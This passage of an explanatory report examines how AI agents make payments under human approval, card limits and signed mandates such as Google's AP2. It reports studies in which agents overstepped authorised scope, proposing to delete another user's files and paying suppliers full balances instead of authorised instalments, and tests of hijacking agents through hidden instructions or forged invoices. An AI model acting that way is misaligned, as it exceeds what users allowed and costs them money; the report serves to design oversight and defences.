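Despite these results, Anthropic recommends that users themselves review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems that customers depend on). This advice is compatible with the human catch rate of 13.6%, because someone who stops to examine one change to a live database is doing something different from a tester answering the fortieth prompt of the day. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories published by Anthropic, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto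 who leaves auto mode when working on production systems and verifies each action by hand. Users at two other companies keep control of messages to other people. A supplier payment resembles both cases, since it changes a live account and reaches someone outside the company.

### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Even before auto mode, people moved away from approving each action as they got used to the tool. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Over the same range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent rose from about 5% to about 9%. (A turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages.)

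Anthropic thinks experienced users watch the work and step in when it goes wrong, instead of approving every step beforehand. That's plausible, but not every interruption stops a dangerous action. In 32% of interruptions, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who reach 750 sessions are also those who liked the tool enough to keep using it.

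Interrupting works in programming because a task can run for many minutes and the user can reverse most of it. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the agent actions it sampled from its public API were irreversible. An agent can send a payment in a second, which leaves no time to interrupt. A company that wants to supervise payments this way has to create a delay between scheduling a payment and releasing it, like the one GitLab has between its Wednesday deadline and its Thursday payment run.

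### When nobody has stated the limits

Auto mode does much worse when it isn't clear what the user has authorised. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested it on deliberately ambiguous requests and found that it let through 81% of actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

A follow-up study, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), explains much of that failure. It tested the automated checkers in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files for a range of support tickets, without saying whose files. The agent should have deleted only the user's own, but it proposed deleting someone else's and the checker approved. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions in the study, 132 broke limits that appeared neither in the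 request nor in anything the agent had read, so a human approver with only that information would also have had to guess.

Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating the limits, and had the checkers judge the same actions again. The checkers had approved between 67% and 92% of out-of-scope actions, depending on the product, and now approved between 8% and 26%. They also blocked fewer legitimate actions, with Claude Code's rate of wrong blocks falling from 42% to 2%. Using a stronger model as the checker didn't reliably help. When the agents repeated the tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

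This is encouraging for payments, where the limits are easy to write down. "Pay the printers what we owe" is unclear in the same way as "delete my old files", but an instruction can name the invoice, the bank account and a maximum of $6,720. Stating a limit doesn't guarantee that an agent will respect it. In Rupawalla's simulated banks, Claude Opus 5.5 paid suppliers their full balances when it was authorised to pay only instalments. Comparing two amounts takes no judgement, so a company should have ordinary software do it and leave the classifier only the questions that can't be reduced to a comparison.

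Forged invoices are a harder problem for a classifier built like Anthropic's. If the user asks the agent to pay a supplier and the agent pays the account on a convincing forgery, the command matches the request. The classifier would need the invoice and the supplier's records to detect the fraud. Yang and colleagues found that such information can help. Across nine models given the same test, stating the limits cut the share of missed actions to 9%, and adding the results of the agent's earlier commands cut it to 2%. But Anthropic has a good reason for withholding those results, and a payment classifier that reads invoices would be reading documents that a fraudster may have written.

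The risk from hidden instructions in such documents may be falling. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack its newest models in auto mode succeeded. With permission checks switched off, the average success rate was still just 0.09%, so most of the resistance seems to come from the models themselves. The developer Simon Willison accepts that constantly prompting people doesn't work, but he wants more independent confirmation of these results and would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm (Willison, 2026, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). A forged invoice can also succeed without any hidden instruction, as long as it looks genuine.

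### Would people approving payments do better?

There are good reasons to doubt that 13.6% applies to a finance department. The testers had no money at stake and weren't working on their own projects. An accounts payable clerk who has to explain missing money to a manager might be far more careful than they were. Anthropic also sells the product whose classifier did well in the comparison.

But dangerous requests are rare, and people tend to miss rare things even when they are looking for them, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment, in which people missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1 in 100 did.

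Professionals with real responsibilities show the effect too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of fourteen radiologists over nine months, slowly enough that only about 1% of the cases they read showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in a single session, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12%. The second setting was also obviously an experiment, which ought to have made the radiologists less careful, yet they did better.

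High stakes therefore don't solve the problem, although incentives seem to help somewhat. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, rewards made people better at finding rare targets, but rarity had the stronger effect when the two conflicted.

Still, the radiologists caught 70% of cancers, about five times the testers' rate of 13.6%. Rarity can't explain that difference. A more likely explanation is that the radiologists were there to look for cancer, while the testers were trying to code when a prompt interrupted them. If so, a clerk whose job is to check invoices would do considerably better than the testers, but a department head who approves invoices on a phone between meetings might not.

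The size of the effect for payments is hard to guess from laboratory work. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that when targets are rare, people become less ready to report one but not reliably worse at telling targets from everything else. Professionals were no less prone to this than novices. The shift was larger when people learned after every decision whether they had been right. Payment reviewers rarely get that feedback, so the experiments may overstate the effect for them. But the shift also grew as targets became rarer, and most of the experiments put a target in 2% to 5% of displays. Wrong payments may be much rarer than that, in which case the experiments could understate the effect. Reading an invoice is also only loosely like searching a picture.

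Researchers also disagree about why people miss rare targets. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, mainly blame drifting attention. If they are right, shorter review sessions might help more than telling reviewers to be suspicious.

### People approving an agent's spending

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) is the closest study to payment approval. Its 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Some actions spent money, and others sent information, deleted things or read private data. Seven of the 18 went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action, a second had a model review the actions, and a third set rules in advance, choosing "allow",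 "ask" or "never" for each kind of action.

Participants who reviewed every action blocked roughly 60% of the seven overreaching ones, and the automated reviewer blocked about 54%. With so few participants, that gap is too small to show which is better. The group with standing rules blocked only about 40%. So people can catch far more than 13.6%, at least when they have only 18 decisions to make, more than a third of the actions are out of bounds and they have just practised on examples. An approver with hundreds of mostly correct invoices has none of those advantages. In the earlier example of a $3 review, raising the catch rate from 13.6% to 60% would lower the break-even loss from about $11,000 to $2,500.

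The poor result for standing rules came mostly from how people used them. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent the decision back to them later. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went through, people had approved 133 when asked, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. The rules cut prompts from 18 to about 11 but didn't reliably save time once Yan included setup time. A company that replaces per-payment approval with a long list of exceptions could likewise find that people still decide most cases and are no better informed when they do.

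### Planting wrong payments

Planting errors, recommended in the previous section as a way to measure the catch rate, may also raise it. Airport scanners project false images of weapons into real luggage and tell screeners when they have spotted one. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea with letters on a screen. Participants searched 250 displays, a tenth of which contained a target. When the researchers mixed in 50 more displays that had a known target and told participants afterwards where it was, participants found more of the real targets.

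In a second experiment with two kinds of target, people improved more at finding whichever kind the researchers planted more often. If this holds for invoices, planting changed bank accounts would make reviewers better at noticing them but might do little to help them notice inflated quantities or duplicate bills. A company would then have to plant each kind of error it wants reviewers to catch, often enough that they come to expect it.

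## Agent wallets: from approving each purchase to setting a budget

An agent wallet lets an AI agent pay without learning the user's card number. Consumer agent wallets rely on the same kind of approval prompt as Anthropic's experiment, in which testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. In late November 2026, the wallets from Stripe and OpenAI still required a person to approve every purchase. Both companies plan to let users set a budget instead, as businesses already can with cards made for agents.

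### A purchase through Stripe's Link wallet

Stripe, which processes payments for online businesses, launched its wallet for agents on 29 April 2026 as part of Link, a service that stores a shopper's cards and bank accounts. Hill describes how the wallet works in *Giving agents the ability to pay*. The user first connects an agent to Link. To buy something, the agent sends Link a spend request with the amount and an explanation of the purchase. Link notifies the user, who approves or refuses the request. If the user approves, Link gives the agent a one-time card, or a token that serves the same purpose, and the agent completes the checkout.

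The user approves with a passkey, fingerprint or face scan. Link doesn't accept a password, because it wants to be sure that only a human can approve. If the user doesn't answer in time, the request expires and nobody pays. (Link's help page gives the time limit as 30 minutes in one place and 10 in another.)

The approval covers only the amount, though a user might expect it to cover the item too. If someone asks for a large blue shirt and approves $60, but the agent buys a different shirt, Link holds the user responsible and suggests returning the shirt to the shop or complaining to the agent's maker. In effect, the user has given the agent a $60 budget for one purchase. A monthly budget gives the same kind of permission for more purchases over a longer time.

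At launch, Hill wrote that Stripe planned to let people set spending limits and choose when an agent could buy without further approval. Seven months later, Link still required biometric approval for every purchase. In Stripe's developer guide, *Link Agent Wallet*, the customer also approves each spend request. Link sets a daily spending limit that users can't raise, and purchases within it still need approval.

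### ChatGPT Wallet and Walmart's Agent Profiles

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November 2026, initially for US subscribers to its Pro plan who use Dots, its personal agents. A Dot can find a product and prepare the order, but the user has to approve the payment. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a screen that shows the items, the total and the card, where the user approves the payment with a check such as Face ID. The card network then issues a substitute card number for the purchase, and the wallet keeps a record of what the user authorised. Because the screen lists the items, an attentive user could notice a wrong item before paying.

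OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) presents the security check on every purchase as one of the wallet's main features. But Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, quotes the company's plan to eventually let users delegate purchases entirely, within limits on spending, product category or time that they approve in advance.

Walmart is offering that choice sooner. It announced Agent Profiles on 21 October in *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (Walmart, 2026). Customers will be able to require approval for every purchase or let an agent buy on its own up to a limit they set, according to *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (The Straits Times, 2026). In *Walmart lets AI agents buy within customer-set limits*, Rijo (2026) gave $50 and $100 as example limits and reported that the profiles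 would arrive within a month. How well such a limit protects a customer depends on whether it applies to each order or to total spending. A $100 limit per order, with no limit on the number of orders, would let an agent spend $1,000 in ten orders.

| Product | Does a person approve each purchase? | Other limits on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Link's agent wallet | Yes, but only the amount | One-time card, and a daily limit set by Link |
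| ChatGPT Wallet | Yes, after seeing the items, total and card | Substitute card number, issued after approval |
| Walmart's Agent Profiles, as announced | The customer decides | A spending limit set by the customer |
| Stripe's Issuing for agents | Only if the business asks for it | Limits on amount, merchant category and number of uses |

These approvals protect only payments made through the wallet. If a user also lets an agent sign in to a shop that has saved the user's card, the agent may be able to buy there without asking anyone. A company has to block other ways for the agent to pay before relying on a wallet's approvals or limits.

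### After a thousand approvals

Jack Forestell, Visa's chief product and strategy officer, expects people to tire of approving each purchase an AI agent makes. He spoke in June 2026 at the event where Visa announced that it would let agents inside ChatGPT pay with Visa cards (Ortutay and Sweet, 2026, *Visa thinks it's a great idea for AI agents to shop*). He expects people to approve most purchases at first, but after they have done so a thousand times, the agent will ask, "Do you want me to just not check?"

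The June plan already let users set spending caps, approval thresholds and merchant restrictions, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay*. But the wallet OpenAI built with Visa required approval for every purchase when it launched five months later. So the companies have been more cautious in practice than the June announcement suggested.

For small purchases, the arithmetic supports Forestell. Suppose each approval takes 15 seconds of someone's time, which costs $0.25 at $60 an hour, and 1 purchase in 500 is wrong. If the person catches every wrong purchase, approval is worthwhile only if a mistake would cost at least $125. At the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers, a mistake would have to cost about $920.

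A thousand approvals are poor evidence that an agent is reliable. If 10 of the thousand purchases were wrong, a person who catches 10–20% of errors would have refused one or two and approved the others. Returns, disputes and reconciled accounts are a better record of the agent's mistakes. Even then, a thousand purchases of $20 are weak evidence of how the agent would handle one of $5,000.

The approval step helps even when the person barely reads the screen. A fraudster who takes control of an agent still can't supply the user's fingerprint. An agent stuck in a loop can't make a hundred purchases unless the user approves all of them, and most people would notice before then. The approval also leaves evidence for a dispute. Forestell says Visa will keep asking whether the customer meant to make the purchase and whether the merchant processed it correctly. A record of the approval helps answer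 the first question, although it may count against a customer who approved without looking.

In Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026), Mastercard's Sherri Haymond argues that an agent's purchase should "strengthen, not bypass" the trust people have in payments. That doesn't necessarily require a person to approve each purchase. Cross (2026) reports in *AI Agents Payment Authority Pushed by Walmart and Banks* that FIS, a large payments processor, recommends adding friction through the card itself, by giving agents virtual cards with spending limits, lists of permitted merchants and automatic expiry. Cross also reports that JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and other large US banks block unauthorised outside agents from moving customers' money, so a company should ask its bank before planning to let an agent pay from its account.

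Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, argues that approval of every purchase won't last and shouldn't last, because an agent that needs it is only "a faster checkout button". But Wagman points out that there is no settled rule for who bears the loss when a purchase was authorised and delivered but wasn't what the user asked for. The user, the agent's provider, the merchant and the payment company could each blame another. Until there is one, a company that drops the approval should assume it will bear such losses itself.

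### Limits that the card enforces

Businesses can use Stripe's *Issuing for agents* to give each agent its own virtual card. The agent can then make purchases without asking for approval, within limits the business sets and Stripe enforces.

One of Stripe's examples allows up to $100 per payment and $1,000 a month. Another lets an AI travel agent use its card only at airlines and hotels. The business can also issue a card that stops working after one use, so anyone who later steals the number can't spend with it.

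A business can add its own checks through real-time authorisation. Before each charge goes through, Stripe sends the business's software the amount, the merchant's name, category and location, and any notes the business attached to the card. In Stripe's example, Acme Supplies tries to charge $99 to a card the business issued for order 8821, with Acme as the permitted supplier. The software can compare the merchant and amount with the order, check whether the agent has tried to pay unusually often, and read Stripe's fraud score before approving or declining the charge.

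By default, the software has two seconds to answer, which is too short for a person to review the charge. It can decline a doubtful charge and ask someone whether the agent should try again. If the software doesn't answer, Stripe applies the card's ordinary rules. The card's limits therefore need to be strict enough to protect the business while its server is down.

Stripe's example doesn't include a list of items, so a charge from Acme for the expected $99 would pass even if the agent had ordered the wrong part. The business could catch that mistake by comparing Acme's order confirmation with the original request, a check closer to the three-way match that accounts payable already performs.

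Stripe also suggests having agents review past transactions, freeze a card after a suspicious one and dispute overcharges without human oversight. Freezing a card is fairly safe to automate, since the business can reactivate it. But the agent that spends the money shouldn't also decide which of its payments look suspicious, because that would remove the separation of duties.

### The most an agent can spend before anyone looks

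Under Stripe's example limits, an agent could make ten payments of $100 and reach its monthly limit within minutes. The most it can spend before anyone looks is therefore $1,000, if someone reviews the card before the limit resets. More generally, the maximum is

*X* = *k* × *b* × *m*

where *k* is the number of cards, *m* the monthly limit on each, and *b* the number of monthly allowances available between two reviews. If the company also allows only *n* payments a month of up to *p* each, it should replace *m* with *n* × *p* whenever that is smaller. Allowing five payments of $100, for example, lowers the maximum to $500.

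The table assumes that each monthly limit resets on the first of the month.

| Arrangement | Maximum spending between reviews |
|---|---|
| One card, $100 per payment, no total limit | Everything the card can draw on |
| One card, $100 per payment and $1,000 a month, reviewed at each month's end | $1,000 |
| The same card, reviewed on the 15th | $2,000 |
| Twenty such cards, reviewed at each month's end | $20,000 |
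| Twenty such cards with a shared limit of $5,000 a month | $5,000 |

In the third row, the agent can spend both June's and July's allowances between the reviews on 15 June and 15 July. The company could avoid this by moving the review to the end of the month. A daily limit of $100 would also help when nobody is watching. An agent that malfunctions on Friday evening could then spend at most $400 by Monday morning, $100 on each of four calendar days, instead of the whole $1,000.

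A monthly limit on each card doesn't cap an agent's total spending if the agent can get a new single-use card for every task. With fifty cards limited to $100 each, it can spend $5,000 without exceeding the limit on any card. A company that issues single-use cards therefore also needs to limit a cardholder's total across all of their cards, which Stripe lets businesses do.

Even then, spending can exceed the maximum, because a merchant first gets authorisation for an amount on the card and later collects the money, and sometimes it collects more than was authorised. In one of Stripe's examples, the business authorised $75 and the merchant took $92. If every payment in a month went over by the same proportion, spending under a $1,000 limit could reach about $1,227. The company can dispute the difference, but must do so within 110 days.

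Alerts also leave some exposure. Stripe suggests notifying someone when spending reaches, say, 80% of the limit. On this card, the alert would go out at $800, and the agent could make two more $100 payments before anyone reacted.

The maximum monthly loss of $1,000 is much larger than the average loss. If 1 payment in 500 is wrong and each wrong payment loses the full $100, ten payments a month lose an average of $2. Having someone review all ten at $3 each would cost $30. Even if the reviewer caught every error, this would be worthwhile only if the agent had more than about a 3% chance each month of wasting the whole $1,000. With a 13.6% catch rate, the chance would have to exceed 22%. Most companies would find it cheaper to accept the risk of losing $1,000 and use the reviewer's time elsewhere.

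A tight limit also blocks good payments. A $96 order with $8 of shipping would fail on a card limited to $100 per payment. The company could raise the limit per payment to $200 and leave the monthly limit at $1,000, which would stop most of these refusals without raising the maximum loss. But the agent could then lose more in a single mistake, so the average loss might rise.

Limiting merchant categories restricts who can receive the money. A fraudster would have to take payment through a merchant account in a permitted category, which is harder than supplying a bank account number on a forged invoice. The limit doesn't lower the maximum either, since an agent can waste $1,000 on hotels.

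### Payments that are valid one at a time

Wagman gives the example of an agent with $5,000 to spend on a family holiday. It books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts an offer without checked bags from the airline's agent. The agent stays within the budget, and every merchant delivers what the agent ordered. A card limited to $5,000 at airlines and hotels would have allowed all of these purchases.

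Approving each payment might not have helped much. The user might have noticed the flight dates, but could easily have missed the bags, and would have had to look up the hotel's location. By the time the user was asked to approve the hotel, the agent would already have bought the nonrefundable flights. The user would do better to see the whole itinerary before the agent paid for any of it. Claude Code's users, similarly, object to plans far more often than to single commands. Wagman suggests adding conditions to the agent's instructions, such as buying nothing nonrefundable without asking, and a signed mandate could include them.

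A spending cap can also miss commitments that cost more than the first payment. An agent with a $100 limit might pay a $100 deposit on a booking that obliges the company to pay another $3,000, or start a subscription that keeps charging after the task is over. The cap would block the later charges to the agent's card, but the company might still owe the money.

*SoK* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of payments between agents on blockchains, counts "misuse under valid authorization" among the main unsolved problems. It distinguishes limits on a single transaction from limits that depend on earlier ones, such as a cumulative total. A total is a fairly crude way to account for earlier payments. If an agent orders the same $90 toner cartridge five times because it never sees the order confirmation, each payment is below $100 and together they use only $450 of the $1,000 allowance.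 Software that recorded the toner order as paid would have refused the second charge, and so would a limit of one payment per order.

### Limiting the number of corrections

*ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that choosing what to count can make a measurable difference, using an example close to supplier payments. A finance agent has four payouts to make, one of 12 units and three of 4 units each. The payer won't be supervising the agent, so for each payout they approve a second possible recipient beforehand, in case a correction is needed, and allow at most one correction. The payer then decides that the 12-unit payout should go to its second recipient.

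The payouts are due before the payment system can verify that decision. Until it can, a payment to either recipient is valid, because the payer approved both in advance. Zheng and colleagues ask how much money an attacker who controlled the agent could send to the wrong recipients in that time. They compare capping the total amount of corrected payments with limiting the number of corrections.

| Payout | Recipient the payer wants | Worst case with an amount cap | Worst case with one correction |
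|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Second | First (wrong) | First (wrong) |
| 4 | First | Second (wrong) | Second (wrong) |
| 4 | First | Second (wrong) | First |
| 4 | First | Second (wrong) | First |
| Units paid wrongly | 0 | 24 | 16 |

The amount cap has to be at least 12, or the system would refuse a legitimate correction to the largest payout. But three corrections of 4 units also fit under that cap, so all 24 units could go to the wrong recipients. If the system counts corrections instead, only one of the small payouts can go wrong along with the large one, so 16 units are at risk.

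No other rule can do better without more information. The payer could equally have decided to correct only the first of the 4-unit payouts, and the system would then have had to pay 12 units to the first recipient and 4 to a second. The system can't tell which decision the payer made, so it has to accept those payments either way. If the payer wanted to correct the 12-unit payout, 16 of the units are wrong.

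The same reasoning gives a general formula when a correction changes the recipient but not the amount. Let *q* be the number of corrections allowed, and suppose it is at most half the number of payments. *H* is the sum of the *q* largest payments and *S* the sum of the next *q* largest. *K* is the largest total, no greater than *H*, that some combination of the payments outside the *q* largest can reach. The amount exposed is then

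*H* + *K* with an amount cap, and *H* + *S* with a limit on the number of corrections.

In the example, *H* is 12, *K* is 12 and *S* is 4. If the four payouts were 6 units each, *K* and *S* would both be 6, and 12 units would be exposed under either limit. The two limits also give the same result whenever the payer allows corrections to half or more of the payments.

In the example, counting corrections reduces the exposure by a third, which Zheng and colleagues prove is the largest reduction possible with four payments and one correction. The gains were smaller when they used 356,613 transaction amounts from an IBM simulation of bank customers. In batches of 16 to 64 payments, with corrections allowed for a quarter of them, the worst-case loss fell by 16% to 17%. With amounts from a set of test payment scenarios, it fell by 10% to 13%. When they allowed one correction, the loss fell by 2.7%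 in the original test scenarios and by 1.3% in a batch of 64 simulated bank payments.

They also ran a small test on existing payment software, with eight payments and up to two corrections. Both limits allowed all 37 versions of the batch that the payer might have wanted, and counting corrections lowered the worst-case loss by 13.7%.

All these figures compare calculated worst cases, using recipients and corrections that the researchers invented. They don't estimate how often an attacker takes control of an agent or how much money a company would get back. They also assume that the payer's list of possible recipients is trustworthy and that every route for making the payments uses the same counter. If the bank's website and the accounting system counted separately, an agent allowed one correction could make two. The method needs little new technology, since a correctly configured counter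 in an ordinary payment system gives the same protection.

Payment systems sometimes act on a correction too late. Zheng and colleagues cite an audit of the City University of New York, where someone cashed an original cheque before the university had stopped it. The university never recovered the resulting duplicate payment of $544.

If some payments can wait until the system has verified the payer's decision, holding them can reduce exposure more than a better limit would. If the 12-unit payout can wait but the three smaller ones can't, the exposure falls to 8 units, whether the company caps the amount or the number of corrections. If all four can wait, it falls to zero. Most supplier invoices are due days after they arrive, so a company can usually hold a payment with changed bank details until it has confirmed the change. It then needs a limit on corrections only for payments too urgent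 to hold.

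## Google's payment protocol: approving an instruction instead of a payment

A card limit controls how much an agent can spend but leaves no record of what the user wanted. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) adds such a record. The user signs either a particular purchase or a set of conditions, and the merchant and payment companies check the signature before any money moves. A user who signs conditions approves an instruction instead of a payment, and the agent can then buy while the user is away.

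Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards (*We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*). The alliance is also drawing on a similar framework from Mastercard, according to PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance*.

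### Two mandates and five roles

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides a purchase among five roles. The shopping agent finds the product and assembles the order. The merchant supplies the product, and the merchant's payment processor collects the money. The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, holds the user's payment details and releases them for a purchase. The trusted surface is the screen where the user reads the terms and approves them. One company can fill several roles, but a language model is not allowed to run the trusted surface.

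Each purchase needs two mandates. The Checkout Mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant. The Payment Mandate covers the amount, payee and payment method, and goes to the credential provider, the payment processor and sometimes the card network. The user therefore doesn't need to show the merchant their budget or the card company their shopping list.

A closed mandate authorises one final purchase. An open mandate sets conditions for a purchase that the agent has yet to choose. (Google's 2025 version used an Intent Mandate for conditions and a Cart Mandate for a finished order, so older descriptions use those names.)

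### One pair of shoes, bought twice

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes sample mandates for a pair of gold sneakers costing $199. If the user is present, the purchase goes like this:

1. The agent puts the shoes in a cart, and the merchant signs a checkout document stating the item, price and return policy.
2. The agent chooses one of the user's cards from the credential provider and drafts the two closed mandates.
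3. The trusted surface shows the user the terms. The user approves with a fingerprint or similar check, and the trusted surface signs both mandates.
4. The credential provider checks the Payment Mandate and issues a payment token for this purchase.
5. The merchant compares the Checkout Mandate with the cart and starts the payment. The payment processor checks that the token belongs to this order.
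6. The merchant and the processor return signed receipts.

Both mandates contain a hash, a short code calculated from the contents of the merchant's checkout document. If anyone changes the price or the shoe size after the user signs, the code no longer matches the document and the merchant has to refuse the order.

If the user will be absent during the purchase, they sign before the first step. The agent drafts two open mandates, and the user approves them on the trusted surface. The sample mandates allow one pair of that model, from one merchant, for at most $200, within an hour. They also contain the agent's public key, so that no other agent can use them. The agent then builds the cart and signs the closed mandates itself. The merchant and the payment companies check the agent's and user's signatures and whether the purchase meets the user's conditions.

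| | User present | User absent |
|---|---|---|
| What the user approves | This pair at $199 | One pair of this model from this merchant, for up to $200, within an hour |
| When the user approves | After the merchant has fixed the price | Before the agent fills the cart |
| Who signs the final purchase | The user | The agent |

The wallets that Stripe and OpenAI launched in 2026 work like the middle column, because a person approves each purchase. AP2 adds little in that case, and according to its own specification, an ordinary online checkout can often do the same job. AP2 is more useful when the user is absent, because it can limit what the agent buys as well as how much it spends. The charge for the wrong part, which Stripe's card limits would allow, would fail under AP2 if the mandate named the right part.

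The documentation assumes that nobody can reliably stop attackers from planting instructions in what an agent reads, so it treats every agent as a possible attacker. Ordinary software must check the mandates, even if a language model handles the rest of the merchant's business. A hijacked agent could still make a purchase, but only one that met the signed conditions.

AP2 is weak at preventing repeated use of a mandate. An agent with a mandate for one pair of shoes must not present it again unless the first attempt failed, but the shopping agent's own software is mainly responsible for enforcing this. Credential providers and payment companies may reject overlapping purchases, but AP2 doesn't require them to, so a company should choose a credential provider that rejects them.

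### Authority and judgement

A valid signature shows that someone with the signing key approved exactly those terms and that nobody has altered them since, which is enough to settle some disputes. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes an agent that buys a shirt after its user told it to find one for under $30 but not to buy it. The retailer has a record of the order, the AI company of the instruction, and the payment service of the charge. Each record is accurate, but nothing links the charge to the instruction. A merchant following AP2 would have refused the order because the agent had no mandate to buy a shirt. A shop that accepts a login the user approved weeks earlier would have allowed the purchase.

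The signature may not be the user's, however. In one version of AP2, the user signs the mandate with their own credential. In the other, the company that provides the agent signs it after obtaining the user's consent on the company's screen. If they later disagree about whether the user consented, the main evidence is the company's signature.

Even the user's signature can't show that the agent understood the request. As Wagman puts it, "Authorization to spend is not authorization to judge." Signed mandates for Wagman's $5,000 holiday would have proved that the agent had permission to book the wrong weekend, the distant hotel and the fare without checked bags.

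A more detailed mandate could have prevented some of the mistakes. The user could have listed the acceptable flights, which would have ruled out the wrong weekend. AP2's date condition wouldn't have helped, because it limits when the payment happens, not when the flight leaves. The user could also have listed acceptable hotels, but would then have done much of the work the agent was supposed to do.

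The agent's choices may also reflect someone else's interests. If a user approves a hotel room for up to $250, the mandate allows the agent to book either the best hotel at that price or one that paid the agent's maker for a recommendation. Wagman notes that OpenAI took no share of wallet purchases at launch but that this could change. Wagman proposes a duty of loyalty like those that bind financial advisers.

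To show that an agent misunderstood a request, the user needs a record of the request. The merchant and the payment companies don't have one, because AP2 deliberately keeps the user's conversation with the agent private. The agent's provider may have one, but may also be the other party to the dispute. A company should therefore keep its own record of its instructions to the agent. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026), a law firm's briefing, recommends that providers also record the agent's permissions at the time, the information it relied on, any warning signs it encountered, and why it did or didn't ask for confirmation.

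The AI AGENT Act, a US Senate bill introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents acting for users to keep real-time records of their actions. But Fortune points out that it wouldn't expressly require the agent's provider, the retailer and the payment service to keep linked records, which the shirt buyer lacked.

### When one approval covers more than the signer meant

In one of AP2's examples, a user wants to buy two concert tickets close to the main stage as soon as they go on sale, for no more than $1,000. The number of tickets and the price are easy to write as conditions, but "close to the main stage" is harder because AP2 limits goods by listing acceptable item numbers. The agent proposes which seats count as close when it drafts the mandate. If it lists the whole lower tier, a user who approves without checking has agreed to seats at the back of that tier.

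The same thing can happen with routine supplies. Suppose an office manager asks an agent to keep the printers in toner, expecting it to buy one or two cartridges this month from the regular supplier. The agent drafts a mandate for orders of up to $100, as needed, with a total budget of $1,000, and the manager signs it. The agent can now make ten $100 purchases of anything, from anyone, at any time. If the mandate instead named the cartridge and the supplier, expired after a month and allowed only two payments, the agent could spend at most $200, and only on toner.

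| Term | What can happen without it | What AP2 offers |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry | The agent buys after the need has passed | An expiry time, which should be as short as the task allows |
| Payee | The agent pays an unfamiliar or fraudulent merchant | A list of permitted payees |
| Items and quantity | The agent buys the wrong thing within the price limit | A list of acceptable items, with quantities |
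| Number of payments | The agent buys the same thing repeatedly | A maximum number, and a minimum interval between payments |
| Refundability | The company can't undo a mistake | No standard condition, though developers can add one |
| When to ask again | The agent goes ahead in a doubtful case | No standard condition, but the merchant or credential provider can call the user back |

The missing refund condition is a significant gap. The merchant's checkout document can state a return policy, such as the 30-day returns on the sample shoes, but the user has no standard way to require that a purchase be returnable. Consumers seem to care about this more than about spending limits. In a survey by the payments company Worldpay, 58% of UK shoppers called the ability to cancel an agent's purchase within 24 hours essential, while 46% wanted clear spending limits, according to *Agentic commerce in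 UK retail*, a report by the trade body The Payments Association.

A company can define its own condition, such as "refundable purchases only". Merchants whose software doesn't recognise the condition must treat it as unmet, so they will refuse the order or ask the user to approve it directly. This is safe, but if few merchants support the condition, a person will again have to approve most purchases.

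Expiry matters because AP2 has no standard way for a user to cancel a signed mandate from outside the agent. The specification recommends only that the agent offer some way to manage active mandates. To stop a year-long mandate early, a user would have to rely on the agent or on the credential provider blocking the card.

Confusing cents with dollars can also widen a mandate. AP2 defines the limit on a single payment in cents, so 20000 means $200. But one of the documentation's examples gives the maximum as 100.50, which only makes sense in dollars. Software that read 20000 as dollars would allow payments of up to $20,000. A company should test that a payment slightly over the limit fails before it gives an agent a real mandate.

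Signing conditions in advance is more like approving a plan than answering a permission prompt. This is encouraging because Claude Code's users questioned plans far more often than permission prompts. But a mandate helps only if the trusted surface shows the conditions in a way that people can question. If a mandate doesn't limit the merchant or the end date, it is easier for people to object when the surface shows "Any merchant, no end date" than when it leaves those conditions blank.

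### Who bears the loss under present law

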